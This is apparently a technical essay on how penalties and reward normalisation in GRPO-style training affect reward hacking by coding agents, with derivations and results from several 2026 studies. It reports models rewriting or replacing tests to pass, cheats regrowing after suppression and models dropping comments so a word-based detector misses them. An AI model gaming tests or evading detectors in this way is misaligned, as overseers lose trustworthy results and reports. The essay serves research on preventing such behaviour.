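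The violation rate also changes as the agent learns. In the simplest model, the agent makes one choice, to violate or not, and training adjusts the log-odds of violating. The expected step in a basic policy-gradient method is proportional to

p(1 − p)(Δ − λ)

where Δ is the extra task reward from violating. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent violates half the time, 0.09 at p = 10% and about 0.0009 at p = 0.09%. A penalty therefore does almost nothing until the agent starts to produce the behaviour, acts strongly while it is common, and does almost nothing again once it has become rare.

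But the same factor multiplies Δ. The task reward can't directly reinforce a violation that the agent never samples, so rarity also protects against learning it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that across many variants of reinforcement learning, models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), when the researchers removed all examples of cheating from the demonstrations a model imitated before reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero for the whole run.

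When a violation occurs, the sign of Δ − λ matters more than how often the penalty applies. If Δ is larger, each sampled violation makes the next more likely, and a rare behaviour can become common. All ten of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on hard problems ended in cheating. If λ is larger, each violation makes the next less likely, but the decline slows as violations become rarer. In the simple model, going from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 90 times as many updates as going from 10% to 5%, so a sparse penalty is much better at keeping a violation rare than at eliminating it. A language model uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so the actual rate of decline could be quite different.

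### Does a suppressed behaviour return?

The task reward continues to shape the model's behaviour after the penalty has stopped. It may reinforce habits close to the violation, such as writing extra test code, or a new variant of the violation that earns more reward. Suppressed behaviour can return this way.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the function that tested their code. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but received little reward for it, because their own solutions failed the checks they put in. From roughly step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed, and this behaviour dominated the rest of training. The rebound appeared in all five seeds for both models.

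Wu and Tang attribute the return of cheating to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, though Llama-3.2-3B still did. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, cheating returned sooner under tighter limits.

The early attempts in this experiment faded because they didn't work, not because a penalty suppressed them. The experiment still shows how a penalty that was once large enough could become too small. A λ of 0.1 would have been enough to discourage the early test rewrites, which earned nothing extra, but far too small to discourage the later ones, which earned 3 points for passing.

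Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide opposing evidence in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, giving it 1 point for passing the visible tests and subtracting λ times a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A monitor that reads the model's internal states produced the score. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. With λ = 10 and their best monitor, the share was 1.5% over the first 120 steps and 0.8% between steps 260 and 360 of a longer run.

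At that late rate, with eight rollouts per step, a successful cheat would appear only about once in 80 steps. Cheating didn't return even though the penalty had few successful cheats to act on. However, the penalty was never truly sparse, because the monitor also flagged failed attempts and gave every rollout a graded score, so this was an easier test than the low rate suggests. At λ = 1, where a fully detected cheat gets the same reward as an honest failure, about 30% of passing solutions were still cheats in the first 120 steps, but none were in the later window. Stopping at step 120 would have made that weight look less effective than it was.

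When Jiang and colleagues replaced the monitor with a simple classifier based on the words in the code, cheating returned to 46% of passing training rollouts, even at λ = 10. By then the model had largely dropped the comments from its cheating code, and the classifier failed to recognise nearly all of the shortcuts, scoring 339 of 344 below 0.5.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether easier problems only delayed cheating. On an easier set of problems, 60% of their unmonitored runs learned the cheat, compared with 100% on the hard set, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps changed the cheating rate only slightly, so easier problems seem to have reduced cheating as well as delaying it.

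They also report that light, infrequent penalties failed to stop cheating at all, but rarity may not be the reason. Their lightest penalty cut the reward for a cheat from 3.5 to 2.0, while an honest failure whose code compiled earned 0.5. That λ was below the break-even weight for problems the model couldn't solve, so applying the penalty more often would not have stopped the cheating.

In these experiments, penalised behaviours returned only as variants that worked better or that the detector missed. However, the runs lasted a few hundred steps on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a much longer run would give the agent more chances to find a new variant.

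A fixed list of penalties works poorly against new variants of a violation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically reads training rollouts and writes penalties for undesirable patterns that the reward appears to favour. A judge model then applies the penalties to every rollout. In counselling and creative writing, this kept down patterns that otherwise spread to most responses. The method requires extra model calls throughout training, and it can penalise a pattern only after the pattern appears in the inspected rollouts.

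### Larger groups

The most direct way to catch a rare violation is to sample more rollouts per prompt, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. At p = 0.09%, it takes about 770 rollouts per prompt, 48 times as many as before, to find a violation in half of all groups. If the designer instead keeps 256 rollouts per update and divides them into fewer, larger groups, the expected number of violations per update stays at 0.23.

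Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare kind of success. They studied rare correct answers to mathematics problems, but a cheat that passes the tests fits the same formula. Let s be the chance that a rollout passes by any means and p the chance that it passes by cheating. The probability is

(1 − p)ᴳ − (s − p)ᴳ − (1 − s)ᴳ

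The first term is the chance that the group contains no cheat. The other two remove the groups with equal rewards, in which every rollout passes honestly or every rollout fails. With p = 0.09% and s = 20%:

| Rollouts per group | Groups with a violation | Groups that update the policy without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 32% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 83% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 96% |
| 32 | 2.8% | 97% |
| 128 | 11% | 89% |
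| 1,024 | 60% | 40% |

At ordinary group sizes, nearly all learning happens in groups without a violation. Plyusov and colleagues show that such updates can move probability away from correct answers that the group happened to miss. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, training with groups of 8 did the most damage to rare solutions. The model then solved 64.1% of mathematics problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 75.0% after training with groups of 2 and 70.1% with groups of 32.

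For a rare violation, that damage would help, since the behaviour might fade without any penalty, though nobody has tested this. The proposed remedy for lost answers could also do harm here, because it multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − success rate)^γ, which gives less weight to groups where most rollouts succeed. If 15 rollouts succeed cleanly and the sixteenth counts as a failure because of the penalty, γ = 0.5 cuts the group's advantages to a quarter of their size.

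### More opportunities and a search for failures

Adding tasks where the model can commit a violation produces more penalties from the same number of rollouts. Raising their share from 1% to 10% increases violations per update from about 0.23 to 2.3. The drawbacks are that someone has to build these tasks, they replace other training material, and they raise the total penalty pressure tenfold.

A designer who wants less noise without the extra pressure can correct for the oversampling with *importance weights*, which multiply each sample by its true probability divided by the probability of sampling it. *FIRE* (2022) trains a system that moves and backs up services across a computer network, sampling rare server failures more often than they occur and using importance weights to correct for the difference. In the coding example, the weights would be 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for tasks with editable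 tests and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for the rest. Leaving the weights out is also legitimate if the designer treats it as an increase in the penalty.

Adversarial search looks for the tasks on which an agent fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, developed an early version for testing simulated robots and cars. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so its own failures were too few to learn from. They instead used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, to train a network that predicts which starting positions lead to a fall. Testing the positions with the highest predicted risk took a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. For the driving agent, random testing took 198 times as many.

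They also estimated failure rates by sampling risky positions more often and applying importance weights. For the humanoid, this took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to produce an estimate that was usually within a factor of three. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) later reported efficiency gains of orders of magnitude with a method that treats the environment as an adversary and adapts its sampling as it learns.

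The search requires extra computing and a trained predictor, and Uesato and colleagues' version works only if weaker agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. Wu and Tang's models changed how they failed during training. Their early test rewrites contained real checks, and later ones contained print statements. A predictor trained on the early attempts might still find tasks where the agent is likely to cheat, but it could miss tasks where only the later method works.

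### Reusing stored violations

Retraining on stored violations needs no new rollouts. But the stored rollouts came from an earlier policy, so an unbiased update must weight each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the earlier policy. If training has cut the violation rate from 9% to 0.09%, the stored violations get an average weight of about 0.01, which removes most of the pressure they seemed to add.

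The weights also become unreliable for long rollouts, because they multiply across tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% less likely, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A few rollouts with unusually high weights can then dominate the update. EleutherAI notes that importance sampling also has difficulty estimating very small cheating rates, because many strings of text produce a successful cheat and a store of past examples may contain few of them. Leaving out the weights keeps the penalty from fading, but part of every update then goes into discouraging text that the agent has mostly stopped writing.

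Storing the task and having the current agent attempt it again is often simpler. The new rollouts come from the current policy, so they need no correction for an outdated one, though replaying the task still changes the training mix. Uesato and colleagues used this approach for testing by rerunning the starting positions that had led to failures in training. On the humanoid, it took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. However, one agent didn't fall from any of the stored positions but still fell from others.

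## How reward normalisation changes the weight that was set

When a group contains a rare violation, GRPO rescales the penalty before it affects the policy. The group's mean and standard deviation both depend on λ, and in some groups the two effects cancel, so λ = 0.01 and λ = 100 produce exactly the same update.

### One penalty in an otherwise equal group

Suppose all G rollouts in a group get the same task reward c, and the detector finds one violation in one of them. The penalty lowers that rollout's reward to c − λ, and the others stay at c. The group mean is then c − λ/G, so the penalised rollout is λ(G − 1)/G below the mean and each of the others is λ/G above it.

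The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

√{[(λ(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(λ/G)²] / G} = λ√(G − 1)/G

Dividing each distance by this number gives the advantages:

A(violator) = −√(G − 1)

A(each other rollout) = 1/√(G − 1)

λ has dropped out. In a group of 16, the violator gets −3.87 and the others get +0.26 for any positive λ. The cancellation breaks down only for tiny weights, because most implementations add a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, even λ = 0.0001 gives −3.72. Nor can a larger λ push harder, since −√(G − 1) is the lowest advantage that any rollout in a group of that size can have.

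If k of the G rollouts incur the penalty, each violator gets −√((G − k)/k) and each clean rollout gets +√(k/(G − k)). A lone violator therefore gets a large negative advantage, equal in size to the positive advantage a lone correct answer would get. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* raises the concern that such a correct answer may be a lucky guess.

GRPO's clipping step does little to reduce the effect of these large advantages. It limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its value when the rollout was sampled, but not the advantage itself, so the first update after sampling uses the full 3.87. The paper's proposed remedy for lucky guesses would make lone penalties worse. It gives every correct rollout a fixed advantage and multiplies the negative advantage of wrong rollouts by the ratio of correct to wrong, so a single failure among 16 would weigh 15 times as much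 as each success.

A designer might welcome the amplification because it strongly discourages a rare violation when one appears, but it also gives the penalty a larger share of the update. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, points out that with right-or-wrong rewards the squared advantages in a mixed group add up to G, the number of rollouts in the group. The same holds for any rewards that aren't all equal. By this measure, a group whose rollouts differ only by a penalty of 0.01 counts as much as one in which half the rollouts solved the task and half failed.

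Multipliers on the whole reward cancel too. A designer might multiply both the task reward and the penalty by ten on tasks that involve production servers, hoping to make those tasks count for more. But a factor shared by every rollout in a group scales the standard deviation along with the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains for a different kind of multiplier. The multiplier has an effect only if the recipe subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

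### A tenfold sweep that changed nothing

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this cancellation with a bonus instead of a penalty. The agents were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and one environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points. At each step the agent also predicted its next observation and earned λ times the improvement in its prediction score since the previous step. These bonuses could total at most λ per episode, so at λ = 0.01 they were worth no more than a thousandth of a completed task.

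Wang tried λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agents finished training with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. They had become nearly perfect at predicting their surroundings and had almost stopped doing the tasks. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend across the tenfold range. When Wang kept the bonus and removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

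The problem began in groups where every attempt failed. These attempts all received the same task reward, so their rewards differed mainly in the tiny bonus, and standardising made those differences as large as differences in task reward would have been.

Wang used groups of four, but the software treated every step of every rollout as a separate sample and standardised up to 200 of them together. This raised the maximum possible advantage from 1.73 to about 14, which made advantages of 7 to 9 possible. A penalty attached to one action could therefore weigh far more than a penalty on the whole rollout.

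This result comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, and it concerns a bonus available at every step, which is very different from a sparse penalty. The cancellation also happens only when one term accounts for most of the variation in reward within the group. Wang's agents lost 0.1 for each invalid action, so λ would matter again in any group where that penalty and the bonus varied by similar amounts.

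### When the task rewards differ

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that standardising the rewards in a group of two keeps only the sign of their difference. If one attempt passes by cheating and the other fails honestly, the cheating attempt gets a standardised reward of +1 at any penalty weight λ below 1 and −1 at any λ above 1.

Larger groups respond more gradually. Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts. Four pass the tests, but in one of those four the agent edited the tests. The other four fail, and the agent left the tests alone in all of them.

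| λ | Clean and correct (3) | Violator (1) | Wrong (4) | Gap between clean correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 | 2.16 |
| 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
| 2 | +1.13 | −1.89 | −0.38 | 1.51 |
| 10 | +0.56 | −2.62 | +0.24 | 0.32 |
| 100 | +0.40 | −2.65 | +0.36 | 0.03 |

At a penalty weight of λ = 1, the violating response and the wrong answers earn the same reward, so they get the same advantage. Above λ = 4, the single penalty lowers the group mean below zero, which gives the wrong answers a positive advantage. At λ = 10, for example, the update makes these unpenalised wrong answers more probable.

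Raising λ from 10 to 100 barely changes the violator's advantage, which was already close to its limit of −2.65, but it shrinks the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers by another factor of ten. Beyond a certain point, a larger weight therefore adds almost no deterrence and mainly removes the group's training signal about the task. This loss is small when violations are rare, because few groups contain one. It matters most when violations are common, which is also when a designer is most tempted to raise λ.

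### Standardising the task and the penalty separately

The method that Liu and colleagues proposed, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward before adding them up. For reward k and rollout j:

Aₖ(j) = (rₖ(j) − group mean of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ

A(j) = w₁A₁(j) + w₂A₂(j) + … + wₙAₙ(j)

The weights w apply after the division, so the division can't cancel them. A last step normalises A over the whole batch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which keeps the updates a similar size however many rewards there are.

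In the group of eight, the standardised task reward is +1 for the four passing attempts and −1 for the rest. The standardised penalty is −2.65 for the violator and +0.38 for the others. With equal weights, and before the batch step, clean correct answers get 1.38, wrong ones −0.62 and the violator −1.65. The gap between clean correct and wrong answers is 2 whatever the penalty's weight. A penalty weight of 0.1 now also takes effect in an otherwise equal group, where a lone violator among 16 gets −0.39 instead of −3.87.

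Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. With two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1, there are six possible pairs of totals, but GRPO produces either no update or an update of one fixed size. Under GDPO, when the other rollout earns no rewards, a rollout that earns both gets twice the update of one that earns a single reward.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extended the argument to continuous rewards, in this case for the precision, coverage and fluency of image captions. They proved that if the rewards are summed before normalisation and the competing rollouts are held fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total reward. With λ = 0.4, a violation that passes every test therefore receives the same advantage as a clean attempt with a partial score of 0.6. Choosing λ = 0.4 sets exactly that exchange rate, so the result is hardly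 a malfunction.

The stronger reason to standardise the rewards separately is that their scales may differ by accident. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a score between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When the rewards were added before standardising, the certainty term outweighed the score in the gradient by about a factor of ten.

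Standardising each reward separately can also erase differences between rollouts. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts that all total 1, two because they earn only the first reward and one because it earns only the second, and write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the advantages would be zero, because the two standardised rewards cancel in every rollout. The same can happen when the coding agent faces a bug it can't fix, if every passing attempt is a detected cheat and every other attempt an honest failure. The combined advantage is then (1 − w) times the standardised task reward, where w is the weight on the standardised penalty and the task has weight 1, so the break-even weight for such groups is exactly 1.

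### Tool calls, and what happened without the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to choose the right software function and fill in its arguments. They rewarded both correctness and format, and trained small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. These are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of this skill:

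| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's gains are modest, and on the larger model the difference in format is only 0.6 points. The 0% format score from subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is much more striking. The model learned to choose tools about as well as before but lost what little ability it had to follow the format. Some well-known recipes, including Dr. GRPO, also skip the division, which seems the obvious way to stop λ from cancelling.

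Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The scales of the two rewards may also have contributed. A correct tool call could earn 6 points more than a wrong one, while correct format earned 1. Ordinary GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group whose answers differ only in format gets a full-strength update. Without that division, the update is small compared with those from groups that differ in correctness. If so, the same division that amplifies a stray penalty also helped the model learn the format.

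Removing the division by the standard deviation has worked well elsewhere. It fixed the problem with Wang's agents, where nobody wanted to amplify the small term. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, rewarding it for well-calibrated probabilities. With standardisation, the forecasts grew too extreme and scored steadily worse, although the model picked the right outcome about as often. There was only one reward, so no term could be outweighed by another.

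In the group of eight, subtracting only the mean at λ = 10 gives clean correct answers an advantage of 1.75, wrong ones 0.75 and the violator −8.25. The gap between correct and wrong answers stays at 1 for every λ, so training still favours correct answers over wrong ones. But wrong answers also get a positive advantage, and the violator's negative advantage grows linearly with λ, which can make updates very large.

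### A sweep with an actual penalty

Tool formats are very different from safety rules. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a closer case, in which a simulated agent should reach a goal and stay out of lava. It compares standardising the summed rewards with standardising each reward separately, at nine lava-penalty weights from 0 to 1.

With summed rewards, the smallest penalty in the sweep, 0.01, already cut lava visits to nearly the minimum. With separate standardisation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose. These agents also reached the goal more often, and their results varied less between seeds. Adding a battery penalty of 0.1 made the separately standardised agents enter lava more often at lava weights up to 0.5, as one would expect when another objective competes with avoiding lava. With summed rewards, the battery penalty made no visible difference to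 the lava rate.

The derivation above probably explains this. When all attempts in a group do equally well on the goal, a penalty weight of 0.01 applied before standardising has the same effect as a weight of 1, while a weight applied after standardising stays at 0.01. Whether gradual control is better depends on the designer's aim. A designer who wants no lava visits at all might be happy with a weight that overshoots, but more tasks would go unfinished.

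### Length weights that barely mattered

Standardising each reward separately doesn't guarantee that the weights work as intended. Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and a second reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. They kept the first weight at 1 and set the second to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They then repeated the sweep with a *conditioned* length reward, which a short answer earned only if it was correct. The table gives the share of answers over the limit on AIME, a set of competition problems. Before training, that share was 85.6%.

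| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

In the ordinary version, halving the weight barely changed the rate, and not consistently in one direction. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, which was small compared with the drop from 85.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's preference for the easier objective, which here is writing less. Cancellation can't fully explain it, because GDPO applies its weights after standardising and its results changed almost as little.

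Conditioning made the effect of the weights more predictable, with each cut in the weight producing more long answers under both methods. Under GDPO, almost the whole change came between 1.0 and 0.75, and cutting the weight from 0.75 to 0.25 added less than one percentage point to the share of long answers. At a weight of 1.0, conditioning also raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. The sweep seems to rest on one run per setting, so small differences mean little.

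These rewards are for length and format, not safety penalties. The closest equivalent for a safety rule would be to make the task reward conditional on compliance, so the coding agent would earn its point only if it left the tests alone. An attempt that cheats would then earn 0, the same as an honest failure. This is the λ = 1 row of the group of eight, and the effect of this scheme depends heavily on what the rule forbids.

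### When a penalised success earns nothing

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the bad case. A 1.5-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for a short correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a reduced reward for a correct answer that was too long. An answer was too long if it was more than 10% longer than the shortest correct solution found so far for that problem, so the standard tightened during training. The experiments tested reduced rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, equivalent to penalties of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

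| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,780 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

At 0, a long correct answer earned no more reward than a wrong one, so the model gained no reward from working carefully on problems it couldn't solve briefly. It learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong.

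When the rule forbids editing tests, giving a cheat the same reward as an honest failure is much less worrying, because nobody wants the cheat. But safety rules often also penalise useful work. If a designer forbids all changes outside one folder, and half the bugs need such a change, a penalty of 1 gives those repairs no more reward than giving up.

To normalise rewards, Bian and colleagues divided by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the standard deviation. When they switched back to the standard deviation and kept the middle reward at 0.5, AIME24 accuracy rose from 28.8% to 35.4% and answers grew from 5,350 to 8,696 tokens. On that benchmark, changing the denominator had about as much effect as easing the penalty from 0.5 to 0.3. On MATH-500, the denominator made less difference to length, and the standard deviation gave lower accuracy. A penalty copied from another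 recipe may therefore behave quite differently if the normalisation differs, even if every number in the reward function is the same.

### Is separate standardisation just another weighting?

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPO remains "a form of implicit reward weighting". GDPO still combines all the rewards into one advantage before the update, so conflicting goals still pull the same parameters in different directions.

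The implicit weight is easy to write down. If w is the weight on the standardised penalty, then within a group GDPO ranks rollouts as if the designer had used

λ(effective) = w × (standard deviation of the task reward) / (standard deviation of the violation count)

In the group of eight with one violator, this is 0.5/0.33, or about 1.5. It would be 1 if four of the eight rollouts were violators, and it is about 2.1 with one violator among 16 rollouts, half of which pass. The designer's single w therefore becomes a different λ in every group, larger when violations are rare in the group and larger again in bigger groups. That may suit a rare and serious violation, but doubling the group size to reduce noise also changes the penalty.

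Liang and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons on safety. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for usefulness and harmlessness, and averaged the two scores on three test sets. Summed GRPO scored 3.26, 3.53 and 5.57, and GDPO scored 3.20, 3.53 and 5.56. In their tool-calling experiment, by contrast, correct format reached 93.8% with GDPO and 64.4% with summed GRPO. The safety scores were continuous and available for every answer, so perhaps there was little mismatch for separate standardisation to correct. Nobody has yet run this comparison with a sparse penalty on a language-model agent. (Liang and colleagues also had a rival to promote, which trains one policy per reward and blends them when generating text. It beat both methods on all three sets, by small margins.)

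*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated training logs, lists four runs that standardised each reward separately. None beat a simpler baseline with one combined reward that gave credit for secondary goals only when the answer was correct. One of the four runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are only weak evidence against the method itself.

### Reward clipping and batch whitening

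Some algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range. With a floor of −1, a failed attempt with one violation earns −1 whether λ is 1 or 50. Others *whiten* over the whole batch, dividing by the standard deviation of all its rewards instead of each group's, as TRiMS does to stop rare rewards from producing huge updates. The size of the advantage then depends on λ again. For example, if half of a batch of 256 rollouts succeed and the only violation is in a group of 16 where every attempt succeeds, the violating attempt's advantage is about −0.19 at λ = 0.1 and about −12 at λ = 10. GRPO would give −3.87 in both cases.

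## When the detector misses violations or flags innocent behaviour

The break-even weight is easy to calculate when the detector is perfect. Real detectors miss some violations and flag some innocent rollouts, and both errors raise the weight a designer needs.

### The break-even weight with detection errors

Let the *hit rate* d be the share of violating rollouts that the detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* f the share of innocent rollouts that it flags. A violating rollout then loses λd on average, and an innocent one loses λf. Suppose a violation earns a task reward of T₁ and an honest failed attempt earns T₂. The violation earns less on average when T₁ − λd < T₂ − λf, which rearranges to

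λ > (T₁ − T₂) / (d − f)

For the coding agent with a bug it can't fix, the break-even weight rises from 1 to 1.25 when d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and to 2.5 when d = 0.7 and f = 0.3. If d = f, the detector flags cheating and innocent behaviour equally often, so no weight deters cheating. If d is below f, a larger λ makes cheating more attractive.

The same correction applies to policies that break the rule only some of the time. If each rollout contains at most one violation, the detector flags a fraction Vd + (1 − V)f of the rollouts from a policy with violation rate V. The flag rates of two policies therefore differ by (V₁ − V₂)(d − f), so the break-even weight is the weight for perfect detection divided by d − f.

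Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can't replace d − f. When 0.09% of rollouts contain a violation, a detector that never flags anything is 99.91% accurate but catches no violations.

False alarms also lower the largest weight a designer can safely use. In the first example with a shortcut, careful work and idling, careful work is the best policy in these ranges if the detector never flags an idle rollout:

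| Detector | Lowest λ | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.44 | 16 |
| d = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 0.56 | 5.7 |
| d = 0.7, f = 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

With the worst detector, a designer who is wrong by a factor of three will miss the range. The upper limit falls because the agent can trigger false alarms by working but not by idling. If the detector flagged idle rollouts as often as other innocent ones, the upper limit would instead rise to 20 and 40.

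When violations are rare, false alarms also outnumber correct flags. At a violation rate of 0.09%, a detector that catches 90% of violations (d = 0.9) and flags 10% of innocent rollouts (f = 0.1) produces about 0.2 correct flags and 26 false ones in an update of 256 rollouts. If a group's rewards are equal except for one flagged rollout's penalty, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −3.87 whether or not the flag is correct. Random false alarms mostly add noise because they don't favour any behaviour. But if the detector tends to flag a harmless habit, such as writing extra tests, training will discourage that habit.

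### A benchmark with a loophole

Wong and colleagues published a first version of their coding benchmark in December 2025, with detectors of varying quality. They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A solution earned 3.0 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests.

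Each update used 256 rollouts, as in the full study, but the runs lasted only 200 steps, with three seeds per setting. Without intervention, the model found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of evaluated answers exploited it, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. An answer counted as a cheat only if it passed its own tests and failed the real ones.

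They compared two ways of using a detector. A penalty subtracted 3.0, the full reward for a correct solution. *Screening* dropped flagged rollouts from the update, so that these had no advantage and did not affect the group's mean. Each method ran with five detectors:

- the true labels
- the true labels with random errors, at 90% accuracy
- the same at 70% accuracy
- a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
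- a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5

With true labels, cheating stayed near 0% under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. Both groups of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Cheating also stayed at 0% under the probe penalty, though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. Under screening, models learned to cheat in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with the judge.

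Overall, cheating rose above 20% in one of the 15 penalised runs and four of the 15 screened ones. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, especially because most runs had either very little cheating or a great deal.

Screening harmed coding performance less than penalties did. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the detector flags an innocent solution, a penalty trains the model away from every line of it, while screening only discards it.

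### The run that failed

The one penalised run that learned to cheat used true labels degraded to 90% accuracy. Around step 50, the detector missed a few cheats, which briefly lifted the average reward for cheating above the average for all rollouts. By about step 100, cheats made up 20% of rollouts, or some 50 per update. With that many, the average settled near its expected value:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

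A caught cheat kept only its 0.5 for formatting, while a missed one earned the full 3.5. Wong and colleagues compared the average of 0.8 with the 0.5 that an honest failure earns, and concluded that the penalty was too small. They suggested raising it to 4.0, which brings the cheat down to

0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.1

This calculation leaves out false alarms on honest failures. The later, larger study of November 2026 gives enough detail to include them. It estimates that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average when the model solves 35% of problems and the detector is 90% accurate. That figure equals 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, so the detector's random errors must apply to all honest rollouts, including failed ones. An honest failure therefore earned 0.2 on average, and cheating earned 0.6 more than that, twice the gap in the original comparison.

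The break-even weight for this detector is 3/(0.9 − 0.1) = 3.75. The suggested 4.0 is still just enough, giving a cheat −0.1 and an honest failure 0.1. At 70% accuracy, the break-even weight rises to 3/(0.7 − 0.3) = 7.5, and a penalty of 4.0 would give a cheat 0.7 and an honest failure −0.7.

The later study compares the cheat's 0.8 with the honest attempt's 1.25, which makes cheating look unprofitable even at λ = 3. But the average hides the hard problems. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the relevant number is the model's solve rate s on that problem, and the penalty has to exceed 3(1 − s)/(d − f):

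| Solve rate on the problem | True labels | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 35% | 1.95 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.75 |

When the detector is 90% accurate and the penalty is 3.0, cheating has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. Before training, the model solved these problems about 20% of the time on average, so many of them must have been below that threshold.

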